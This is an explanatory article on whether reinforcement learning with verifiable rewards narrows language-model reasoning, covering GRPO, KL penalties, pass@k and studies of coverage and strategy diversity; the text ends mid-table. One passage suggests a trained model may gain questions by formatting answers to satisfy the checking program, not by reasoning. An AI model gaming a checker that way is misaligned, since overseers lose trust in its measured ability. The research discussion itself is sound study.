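# Whether reinforcement learning narrows the reasoning of language models, and how to measure their understanding

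## How reinforcement learning trains a language model to reason

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains large language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known results or coding tasks with tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, the program marks them, and training raises the probability of the correct ones. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly released family of models, although similar methods existed earlier. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) described RLVR as the standard way to bring out complex mathematical reasoning in a language model. RLVR usually makes models more accurate, but many studies find that it also makes their output less varied. Researchers dispute whether it adds ability, concentrates existing ability, or destroys some of it.

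### The base model and its reasoning traces

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Pretraining adjusts the model on an enormous body of text until it predicts the next token well, and the result is called a base model. Given a maths problem, a base model may continue with a correct solution, since its training text held many solved problems, or with a wrong solution or a second problem.

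Because the draw is random, the same problem yields different text each time. The amount of variation depends on the temperature, a number that rescales the probabilities before each draw. At temperature 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Lower values make the most likely tokens even more likely, and close to 0 the output hardly changes between attempts. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that one of their smaller models did best at temperature 0.2 when it had one attempt at each problem and at 0.8 when it had a hundred, because a higher temperature makes the attempts more varied. Since variety depends partly on temperature, a comparison of two models means little unless it states the temperature used.

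A model does better on hard problems if it writes out intermediate steps before the answer, because every later token depends on those steps as well as the question. The written steps are called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. *DeepSeek-R1*, a paper by the company DeepSeek-AI (2025), includes a trace in which the company's model squares both sides of an equation with nested roots, gets a fourth-degree equation, breaks off with "Wait, wait. Wait." and goes back to the start.

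One way to get a model to produce such traces is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect example traces from people or a stronger model and train their own model to reproduce them token by token. *Tulu 3* used this stage, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, before RLVR. DeepSeek-AI skipped supervised fine-tuning for its experimental model DeepSeek-R1-Zero and applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, an approach researchers call "zero RL". The company hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model explores. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, note that work on code and images usually starts from a fine-tuned model because zero RL is less stable there. So when studies compare a model before and after reinforcement learning, the "before" model is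 a base model in some and a fine-tuned model in others.

### The training loop

Each step of RLVR starts with a small batch of problems. For each problem, the current model produces several complete attempts, called rollouts. The verifier, an ordinary program, compares each final answer with the known one or runs the tests, then assigns a reward. An update then changes the model's parameters, and the next step samples from the updated model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 rollouts per problem sampled at temperature 1, for a total of more than five million rollouts. Its average accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

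The rewards are deliberately crude. *Tulu 3* gave 10 points for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. DeepSeek-AI added a reward for keeping the reasoning and the answer in separately marked parts of the text, but placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes every token as an action, and when only the outcome is rewarded, all actions but the last earn zero. A trace thousands of tokens long therefore gets a single reward, and one that contains a mistake but reaches the right answer earns as much as a sound derivation.

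A second difference from supervised fine-tuning is that the examples in RLVR come from the model being trained, while fine-tuning examples can come from anywhere. A solution that never appears among the rollouts can therefore never earn a reward. Much of the later dispute depends on this difference.

### One step of GRPO, with numbers

The update needs a rule for turning rewards into changes of probability. The most common rule in this literature is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model of similar size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the second model and compares each rollout with the others on the same problem. The result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage:

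advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model produces 8 rollouts and 2 are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. (Some software divides by 7 instead of 8 when computing the standard deviation, which gives +1.62 and −0.54.) Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. Clipping removes the incentive to change any token's probability too much in one update.

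If all 8 rollouts are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, apart from the effect of any penalty term. The same is true when all 8 are wrong, which is a bigger drawback because the model has the most to learn from those problems. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, all 8 rollouts will be wrong about 85% of the times it comes up in training.

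Between these extremes, dividing by the standard deviation affects the size of the advantages. With 4 correct answers out of 8, the advantages are +1 and −1. With 1 correct out of 8, the correct answer gets +2.65, and with 7 correct, the wrong answer gets −2.65. Questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong therefore carry larger advantages, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among the method's biases.

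The formula does not compare the correct rollouts with each other. If one of the two successes above uses algebra and the other a diagram, both get +1.73. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) observes that the thousandth copy of a familiar solution gets the same reward as one the model has never produced.

### The KL penalty

Many versions of RLVR also charge the model for drifting. The charge is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model, usually the model as it was when reinforcement learning began. A coefficient, written β, sets the price. With a high β the model stays close to its old habits unless a change pays well in reward; with a low β it can go wherever the reward leads. (The objective has an exact optimum, in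 which the reference model's own probabilities reappear with extra weight on rewarded answers.)

In the *Tulu 3* experiments, a lower β let the model move further from its starting point. More movement typically went with a lower average score over a broad set of tests, even where the targeted skill improved, though one set of runs showed the opposite. *DeepSeekMath* set β at 0.04. DeepSeek-AI later used 0.001 and also replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps. *AgentMath* (2025) omits the penalty to encourage exploration. A finding about "RLVR" may therefore come from a run with a strong penalty, a weak one or none.

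### Pass@k

Most of the argument over what RLVR does to a model relies on pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues used pass@k to test Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, on 164 programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. On one of the problems, a single attempt succeeded with probability 0.005, but a hundred attempts would include a success about 39% of the time.

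A model's coverage is the share of problems it solves at least once in a given number of attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found that coverage kept growing as they raised the number of attempts over four orders of magnitude. On a test made of real software faults, one model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250.

The direct way to measure pass@5 would be to draw five attempts per problem and look, but the result then depends heavily on luck. Chen, Tworek and colleagues drew a larger number n of attempts instead, counted the c correct ones, and calculated how often a random selection of k from the n would miss all of them. There are C(n,k) possible selections, of which C(n−c,k) contain only wrong attempts, so the estimate for one problem is:

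pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

If two of ten attempts are correct (n = 10, c = 2) and k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and 56 of them include neither correct one, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. Treating 2/10 as the true success rate instead gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67. This second method is biased, because its estimates are too low on average.

### How two curves can cross

Training can improve a model at k = 1 and worsen it at large k. Imagine a test with only two problems. The base model solves the easier one with probability 0.30 and the harder one with probability 0.02. After training, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0. For a known success probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and averaging this over the two problems gives:

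| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 256 | about 1.00 | 0.50 |

The trained model is almost three times as accurate on a single attempt, and by the seventh attempt the base model has overtaken it. The whole difference at the bottom of the table comes from the harder problem, which accounted for one hundredth of a point of the base model's pass@1. (A real model would hardly ever reach a probability of exactly zero. With one chance in ten thousand, though, 256 attempts would still miss about 97% of the time.)

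Real curves cross in this way. In one comparison by Yue and colleagues, on a set of science and mathematics questions called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. A model can also get worse at large k during a single training run. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a smaller mathematics model for 20 passes through its problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

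### Three things "narrower" can mean

Researchers use "narrowing" to mean a fall in pass@256 or either of two other changes, and some of the disagreement in this field comes from not distinguishing the three.

In the loosest sense of narrowing, the trained model words its solutions more uniformly. This is easy to measure. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026), for example, compares the pairs of adjacent words in different correct answers to the same question, but warns that the resulting number is not a direct count of reasoning routes. Two solutions can have almost no sentences in common and still carry out the same calculation.

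Narrowing can also mean that the model uses fewer methods for a given problem. For example, it might solve a geometry problem with either coordinates or a classical construction before training, but always use coordinates afterwards. *DyJR* (2026) reports how many distinct strategies a model used in 16 derivations for each of 50 maths problems. The base model averaged 2.6 per problem, and the same model averaged 1.3 after GRPO. The count included strategies that did not lead to a correct answer, so part of the drop may be the loss of unsuccessful ones.

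The remaining sense of narrowing, the one in the table, is that the model can solve fewer problems. A model that can no longer solve a problem has lost every method for it, but a model can lose some of its methods and still keep the problem within coverage if one working method remains.

Reinforcement learning can broaden the range of problems a model solves while narrowing the range of methods it uses. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 3 billion parameters with GRPO. Its pass@32 rose from 60.3% to 64.4%, but the expected number of distinct approaches among 16 correct solutions fell from 2.30 to 1.79. Models that solve nearly the same share of problems can also differ in how many methods they find. In *EliteReplay*, Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026) compared two ways of training models to write database queries. The pass@128 scores were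 73.7% and 74.8%, but one model found 6.2 distinct correct strategies per question and the other found 9.1. When a model doesn't produce a method, it may never start on it, or it may start and fail to complete it. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* examines this distinction.

Two questions remain. The first is whether reinforcement learning narrows the reasoning of language models and, if so, in which of these senses and what causes it. The second is whether such narrowing is related to understanding, meaning whether a model understands why a solution works and could use it on an unfamiliar kind of problem.

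## The view that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing ability

One of the three main views holds that RLVR makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, but teaches it no new ways of solving problems and causes it to lose some of its rarer successes. Yue and colleagues made the best-known case for this view. In a conference talk on the work, they compared language models with AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that found a celebrated 37th move on its own. They argue that RLVR has not yet led language models to discoveries of that kind, although many researchers expected it to.

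"No new ways" needs a qualification, because a language model gives every token a probability above zero, so every possible solution has some chance of appearing. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that many correct solutions are still too improbable to appear in a realistic number of attempts, and that training could make them likely enough to appear. The dispute is therefore about what a model can produce in practice, and defenders of the sharpening view claim that RLVR seldom produces a solution that the base model would not also have produced within a few hundred or a few thousand attempts.

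### Comparing models before and after training

Yue and colleagues mostly compared models that other groups had trained and released. For maths, they used four base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and one from Meta's Llama family, with 8 billion. Most of the trained versions had learned through GRPO, with a reward only for correct answers. The six maths benchmarks ranged from grade-school word problems to AIME 2024. They tested two more pairs of base and trained models on programming, and one on maths problems with images. Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples, and made up to 1,024 attempts per problem at temperature 0.6.

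The trained models led when each model had one attempt per problem (k = 1). The base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then went ahead, by 9 points on Minerva. On AIME 2024, one trained model started nearly 30% ahead of its base model but eventually fell behind. The same pattern appeared on programming and image problems. The programming result is harder to attribute to lucky guesses, because guessing rarely produces a program that passes every test.

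Averages don't show which problems each model solved, so the team also listed them. On AIME 2024, a base model with 7 billion parameters solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In one stretch of a programming benchmark, a model solved 23 problems before RLVR and 20 after, including one it had missed before. New successes were much rarer than losses in these lists.

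In maths, a model that makes hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. To check for this, the team read the correct traces for problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On the grade-school benchmark, the base model had 25 such problems, and at least one trace was sound for 24 of them. The trained model had a sound trace for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the team first removed problems that a model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, which left 18. The base model rarely solved seven of these. The readers found a sound trace for five of the seven and could not decide on one other. The trained model had a sound trace for four of six. Most rare successes in these small samples were therefore genuine, but the check doesn't measure how much of the gap between the curves would remain without lucky guesses. Critics have since raised wider doubts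 about what pass@k shows.

### Would the base model have written the same traces?

A base model might reach the same answers as its trained version by different reasoning. To find out, Yue and colleagues measured how predictable the trained model's traces were to the base model. Their measure was perplexity, computed over the T tokens of a trace:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens)

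A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 2 means that the geometric mean of the token probabilities was one half. The base model assigned low perplexities to the trained model's traces, similar to those of the traces it was most likely to write itself. Yue and colleagues concluded that the reasoning was already present in the base model.

This is weaker evidence than the curves because it comes from two AIME problems, with 16 traces per problem from each model. Perplexity is also averaged over a whole trace, which hides single steps. If a trace of 1,000 tokens contains one token to which the base model gave a probability of 0.001, that token makes the trace a thousand times rarer but raises its perplexity by less than 1%. A trained model could therefore take a decisive step that the base model almost never takes, and perplexity would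 barely change.

### Six algorithms and a stronger teacher

To test whether the limit came from GRPO alone, Yue and colleagues trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B, with six algorithms. They used 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics problems, for training and 821 others for testing. They also extended the GRPO run to three times its original length. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

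| Model | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |

All six algorithms more than doubled the model's accuracy, but none changed its pass@256 by much more than two points. Three matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256, and all six slightly exceeded it on MATH500, a benchmark from outside the training data. These results are better evidence that RLVR adds little coverage than that it destroys coverage. A clear loss appeared only with longer training. Between steps 150 and 450 of the GRPO run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 on the test problems fell by more than four points.

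Yue and colleagues also concluded that reinforcement learning could still improve models considerably, even if it only sharpens existing ability. With perfect sharpening, a trained model would solve in one attempt everything that the base model solves in 256, and every algorithm fell more than 40 points short of that.

They also considered whether the trained models lost coverage only because their output had become less random. They raised one trained model's temperature until its uncertainty about the next token matched the base model's. Its coverage improved a little but stayed below the base model's, so lower randomness explains at most part of the loss.

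Distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on traces from a stronger model, gave a different result. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and its pass@k curve lay well above the base model's throughout. The comparison serves as a control because it shows that coverage at large k can rise when training brings in solutions from outside the model.

Wu and colleagues made a closer comparison by training the same base model on one dataset with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. With a single attempt per question on Minerva, the reinforcement learning version solved 40.8%, against 36.0% for the fine-tuned version. With 256 attempts, it solved 55.2%, against 66.9% for the fine-tuned version and 63.2% for the base model. Across six benchmarks, reinforcement learning reduced the number of questions solved on four and raised it on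 two, while fine-tuning never reduced it.

### Counting gains and losses question by question

*The Invisible Leash* takes its title from the idea that a trained model cannot stray far from its starting point. Wu and colleagues gave a model and its RLVR-trained version the same questions and sorted them by which of the two solved each one at least once. They did not count the methods the models used.

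*The Invisible Leash* uses ProRL as its main test case. ProRL is Nvidia's prolonged training method, which its developers present as a way to extend what a model can solve. Four of the people who wrote the paper had also worked on ProRL. In most comparisons, the models made between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question.

| Trained model | Preserved | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
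| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B (maths, 256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
| Kangheng-OVR-7B (maths with images) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

Losses exceed gains in every row. The second ProRL model lost 3.6 questions for each one it gained. The gap is much smaller in other rows. A difference of one question, or of seven among nearly 3,000, could easily be due to chance, because a model that rarely solves a question may solve it in one set of attempts and not in the next.

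The ratio of losses to gains also depends on how many questions the model could solve before training. Before its ProRL training, the second model in the table solved 2,563 questions and failed on 841. After training, it failed on 6.8% of the questions it had solved and solved 5.7% of those it had failed. For the OLMo model, both figures are about 12%. Coverage fell, but the models were nearly as likely to gain an unsolved question as to lose a solved one. Most of the starting models had also already learned from a stronger model's traces, so these are not comparisons with raw base models.

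Individual tasks show both effects. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL raised accuracy on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts the model solved every instance both before and after training, which is a clear case of sharpening. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL raised accuracy from 4% to 28% with one attempt but lowered it from 40% to 30% with 1,024.

Of the 48 questions that the second ProRL model gained, 39 were outside mathematics. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned either to combine partial skills more reliably or to write answers in the form the checking program accepts. The second explanation would involve no new reasoning, and they tried to guard against it by making the checker more lenient.

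A small test on a newer model had a similar result. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared Qwen3-14B before and after 200 steps of training. Accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. On a test of 30 problems, that is a drop from 20 solved to 19, which is too small to establish a loss. Verma puts more weight on the trained model's failure to solve any of the ten problems that the base model never solved. This is also limited evidence, because training that raised accuracy by only two points had little chance of adding much new ability.

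### How learning one solution can push out another

These comparisons don't explain why a model should lose solutions that nobody penalised. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, propose a mechanism. All problems share the same parameters, so an update that follows an attempt at one problem also changes the model's answers to others. For a small update, the effect on any other solution is approximately

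change in its log-probability = learning rate × K × advantage of the attempt

Here K measures how much the parameter change that makes the attempt more likely would also make the other solution more likely. If K is negative, rewarding a correct attempt makes the other solution less likely, even if it is also correct. If K is positive, penalising a wrong attempt has the same effect. Nguyen and colleagues call this negative interference.

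Likely solutions have a further advantage, because the model learns only from its own attempts. Suppose that a model gives one correct answer to a problem 90% of the time, a different correct answer 5% of the time and a wrong answer 5% of the time. The mean reward is 0.95. In a simplified model where each answer has its own adjustable score, the average push on that score is the answer's probability times its reward minus the mean:

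- common correct answer: 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045
- rare correct answer: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025
- wrong answer: 0.05 × (−0.95) = −0.0475

Because the probabilities must add up to one, an answer becomes more likely only if its push exceeds the probability-weighted average push, which is about 0.038 here. The rare correct answer's push is below that average, so the answer becomes rarer even though it receives the full reward every time it appears.

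To test the account, Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and tracked the probability it assigned to correct solutions that the base model had written. That probability fell during training, and after about 300 steps, average pass@256 on four benchmarks had dropped below the base model's. Between pairs of checkpoints, coverage fell more when interference was stronger.

Qwen2.5-Math, for example, can solve a problem by writing code or by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems, and it gradually displaced code during training. But code had initially been more accurate on Minerva, so the model lost the better method for that test.

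A correlation between interference and lost coverage doesn't show that one causes the other, so the results of the proposed remedy, SELF, are more informative. SELF trains only on problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong, and adds a penalty for forgetting the base model's answers. It was tested on three models with four benchmarks each. With many attempts per problem, ordinary GRPO scored below the base model in ten of the twelve comparisons, while SELF scored above it in nine. On Minerva, a 7-billion-parameter model had a pass@256 of 66.9% before training, 60.7% after GRPO and 71.7% after SELF. Because SELF changes two things at once, the results don't isolate the cause. They do count against the strongest form of the sharpening view, since SELF is a form of RLVR and usually increased coverage.

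### Sharpening a model without training it

If RLVR only sharpens the base model, sharpening it another way should give similar accuracy without training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this prediction in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They raised the base model's probability for each complete trace to a power α greater than 1, then rescaled the results to sum to one. With α = 4, a trace that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. This method uses only the base model's probabilities, without a program to check answers.

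Lowering the temperature looks like the same operation, but it sharpens one token at a time and takes no account of where each token leads. Here is a small example, adapted from Karan and Du's own. A solution can begin with step A or step B. After A there is a single continuation, and the whole trace has probability 0.44. After B there are two, which give traces with probability 0.28 each. With α = 2, the weights for the first step are:

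| First step | Lower temperature | Power of whole traces |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.44² = 0.194 | 0.44² = 0.194 |
| B | (0.28 + 0.28)² = 0.314 | 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.157 |

Lowering the temperature favours B, because its two continuations have a higher combined probability. Sharpening whole traces favours A, because it leads to the most probable single trace. Karan and Du think this difference matters in reasoning, where a step can look promising but lead only to weak continuations.

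Nobody can compute the rescaled probabilities directly, because that would mean adding up every possible trace. Karan and Du instead used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to draw samples when only relative probabilities are known:

1. The model writes a block of text.
2. The sampler picks a random point in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The sampler compares the probabilities of the two versions and keeps one of them.
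4. After a set number of such rewrites, the model adds another block, and the procedure repeats until the solution is complete.

The rule in step 3 corrects for how likely the model was to propose each version. If the base model does the rewriting at temperature 1, the sampler always accepts a more probable version and accepts a less probable one with probability (new probability / old probability)^(α − 1). With α = 4, it accepts a version half as probable as the old one an eighth of the time. A follow-up paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), improved the results by cutting at points where the model's next-token prediction is uncertain.

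Karan and Du compared their sampler with GRPO on three small models. The sampler nearly matched GRPO on MATH500, which has the kind of problems used in GRPO's training. It could do better than GRPO on HumanEval, a programming test, and AlpacaEval, a set of general requests with no checkable answers. Its answers also stayed varied over repeated attempts, and its pass@k was well above GRPO's.

The near match on MATH500 shows that a base model's probabilities contain a good deal of information about which solutions are correct. Power sampling's wins on other benchmarks are weaker evidence, because GRPO had trained on maths and the sampler had no such specialisation. Despite their similar scores, RLVR and power sampling seem to change a model's behaviour in different ways, because RLVR reduced variety and power sampling did not. The match may also depend on the difficulty of the problems, since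 *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found little or no benefit from power sampling on AIME problems.

### How far the claim extends

In their talk, Yue and colleagues, who defend this view, confined their conclusion to current methods in the open-source community and described RLVR as highly useful in practice. Most of their evidence comes from models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, but they saw the same pattern in a preliminary check on Magistral-medium, a larger model that they considered close to the best reasoning models of its time.

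Yue and colleagues attribute the limit to exploration. A language model has far more possible continuations than a Go program has moves, and most departures from what it learned in pretraining produce nonsense that gets no reward, so the model keeps to familiar solutions. When they raised the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32, coverage at large k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. They left open whether much larger training runs would surpass it.

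They also tested only single-turn tasks, in which the model writes one answer and gets one verdict. They suggest that a model that could act, see the result and revise its approach might find solutions it would never have sampled on its own.

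## The view that reinforcement learning builds new reasoning procedures

A second view is that RLVR can give a model procedures that its base model would not produce in any feasible number of attempts. Its defenders accept that the pass@k curves of base and trained models often converge, but they attribute this to the choice of tests. Most studies use maths and programming problems that resemble the base model's pretraining text. If a base model can already solve most of them within a few hundred attempts, training has little left to add. These defenders think a fair test needs a task that the model cannot have seen before, training in the component skills, and a reward for something the model can achieve only by combining those skills.

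### Composing functions with meaningless names

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) built such a test from 25 short Python functions that alter a string of letters. One removes the vowels, for example, and another doubles every letter. Each function has a name like func_16, which gives no hint of what it does. A problem's level is the number of functions it nests inside one another.

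They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages. In the first, the model was given the code of a single function and predicted its output. They kept the correct traces, deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on them, so that it had to remember what each function name stood for. Training a model on its own successful attempts in this way is called rejection fine-tuning. In the second stage, the model was given only the function names and trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the correct final string. The test problems combined functions that never appeared in the second stage.

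One Level 3 problem asks for func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek"))). The innermost function runs first:

1. func_2 removes the vowels, which turns htoek into htk.
2. func_14 doubles every letter, which gives hhttkk.
3. func_10 alternates lower and upper case, which gives hHtTkK.

After the first stage alone, the model changed the case of the original string, answered hToEk and stopped. A version trained with reinforcement learning on single functions left out the doubling and answered hTk. The version trained on pairs of functions got hHtTkK, although its trace doubled the wrong string at one point and repeated a calculation several times.

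Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on Level 1 to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on Level 2 and near zero on Level 3. When the training included pairs, accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on Level 3 and from 1% to 15% on Level 4, even though the model had never trained on problems that deep. (*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise concludes that practice on single skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them.)

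Rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs did much worse than reinforcement learning. It reached 15% on Level 2, compared with 64%, and never exceeded 2.6% on Level 3, compared with 27%. Both methods learned from the model's own attempts, so reinforcement learning did not benefit from outside solutions.

The pass@k curves depended on problem difficulty. On Levels 1 and 2, the trained model's lead shrank as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had found on ordinary benchmarks. On Level 5, the lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024 attempts. Yuan and colleagues therefore suspect that mixed-difficulty benchmarks hide real gains, because they average results on problems where the model could learn something with results on problems it could already solve.

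The type of mistake changed as well. Yuan and colleagues had another language model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, classify the answers to Level 3 problems. Before training on pairs, more than half of the answers ignored the nesting, and more than a third misread it. Afterwards, none ignored it, and most of the remaining errors were in carrying out a single function.

The skill also transferred to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 95, 14 and 18 can make 99 as 95 + 18 − 14. A model that had learned basic Countdown through fine-tuning solved about 17% of three-number problems. After reinforcement learning on composed string functions, with no further practice at Countdown, it solved 35%. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised the score only to about 20%, so most of the gain came from practice at combining functions. A model that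 had the string training but had not learned basic Countdown failed completely.

The starting point weakens these results, because the first stage of training may have taught the model to stop after one function. That stage used more than 100,000 examples in which one function was always enough. Llama's pretraining data presumably included many nested function calls, so reinforcement learning may have partly restored a habit that the first stage had suppressed.

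### A model whose every step can be checked

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this uncertainty by pretraining a small model from scratch on text they generated themselves. The text consists of long chains of steps that rewrite strings of letters. Each step applies one rule, and the chains follow no particular direction. Under the rules, each of 20 letters can expand into one or more fixed strings, and each of those strings can contract back into its letter. In one set of rules, a expands to qs, q to nd and s to iq.

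The later task has a direction. The researchers grow a long string from a single letter, and the model must contract it back. Given ndiq, it can write qiq, then qs, then a. It earns the reward if the steps have the right format and the last one ends in the right letter. Nothing in the reward checks whether the steps in between obey the rules, but the researchers know all the rules and can classify every contraction the model writes:

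| Type of contraction | Example | Why it is valid or invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | nd → q | It applies one rule. |
| Macro | qiq → a | It combines iq → s and qs → a, in that order. |
| Parallel | ndiq → qs | It applies nd → q and iq → s at once. |
| Spurious | nd → a | No sequence of rules produces it. |

Macro and parallel contractions are valid shortcuts that never occur in the pretraining text. The model needs them because each attempt is limited to 256 tokens. Problems of Difficulty 1 fit within this limit when solved one rule at a time, but those of Difficulty 2 take one step too many, and so on up to Difficulty 5.

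During reinforcement learning, the model first became better at primitive contractions. Macros became more common after about 5,000 training steps and outnumbered primitives by about step 12,500, while parallel contractions appeared later. The model kept finding new macros throughout training, but by the end it had already used most of the macros it wrote at earlier checkpoints. Abdulsalam and colleagues compare this to chunking in human skill, where a practised chess player sees a familiar group of pieces as one unit.

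The pretrained model had up to 1,024 attempts at each of 80 test problems, 16 per difficulty level. It solved ten at Difficulty 1, three at Difficulty 2, one at Difficulty 3 and none at Difficulties 4 and 5. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts.

The token limit partly explains those zeros. With a higher limit, the pretrained model might have solved some of the hard problems one rule at a time. The experiment shows that training produced shorter procedures, but not that the problems couldn't be solved with the rules the model already knew. However, the pretrained model also failed on six of the 16 problems that did fit within the limit.

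### Why rejection fine-tuning levelled off

Rejection fine-tuning improved faster than reinforcement learning at first and then stopped improving. The fine-tuned model wrote many new kinds of contraction, so it did not lack exploration, but most of these kinds were spurious.

Abdulsalam and colleagues trace the difference to the failed attempts, which rejection fine-tuning throws away. For GRPO, they show that the pressure on any feature of a trace, such as a particular shortcut, has the same sign as

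(share of correct attempts with the feature) − (share of wrong attempts with the feature)

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and four are correct. A spurious shortcut occurs in two of the correct attempts and three of the wrong ones. GRPO makes the shortcut rarer, because it occurs in a smaller share of the correct attempts (0.50) than of the wrong ones (0.75). Rejection fine-tuning uses only the four correct attempts and trains the model to reproduce every step in them, including the shortcut where it occurs.

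The formula ignores clipping and the KL penalty. Abdulsalam and colleagues also show that, with unlimited samples and very small updates, the two methods would push the model in the same direction. Their explanation thus applies to training in practice, which uses few samples and many repeated updates.

### The same test on a larger model

In the letter task, every macro is a fixed string, so the model could have memorised the ones that earned reward. To rule this out, Abdulsalam and colleagues ran a second experiment on Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with about 4 billion parameters. The model had to simplify logic circuits, whose gates combine true-or-false inputs. The researchers replaced the names of the gates with arbitrary symbols and used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model what each symbol meant and how to remove one gate at a time. Variable names changed from problem to problem.

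With a limit of 128 tokens, the model again needed shortcuts to solve the harder circuits. The fine-tuned model rarely solved these even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of the four levels beyond the limit. Each of these solutions used at least one valid shortcut and contained no invalid steps.

The table lists the shortcuts by their general form. "Xor" is true when exactly one of its inputs is true, so Y xor Y is always false.

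| Shortcut | Required during reinforcement learning | Circuits where the model used it correctly |
|---|---|---|
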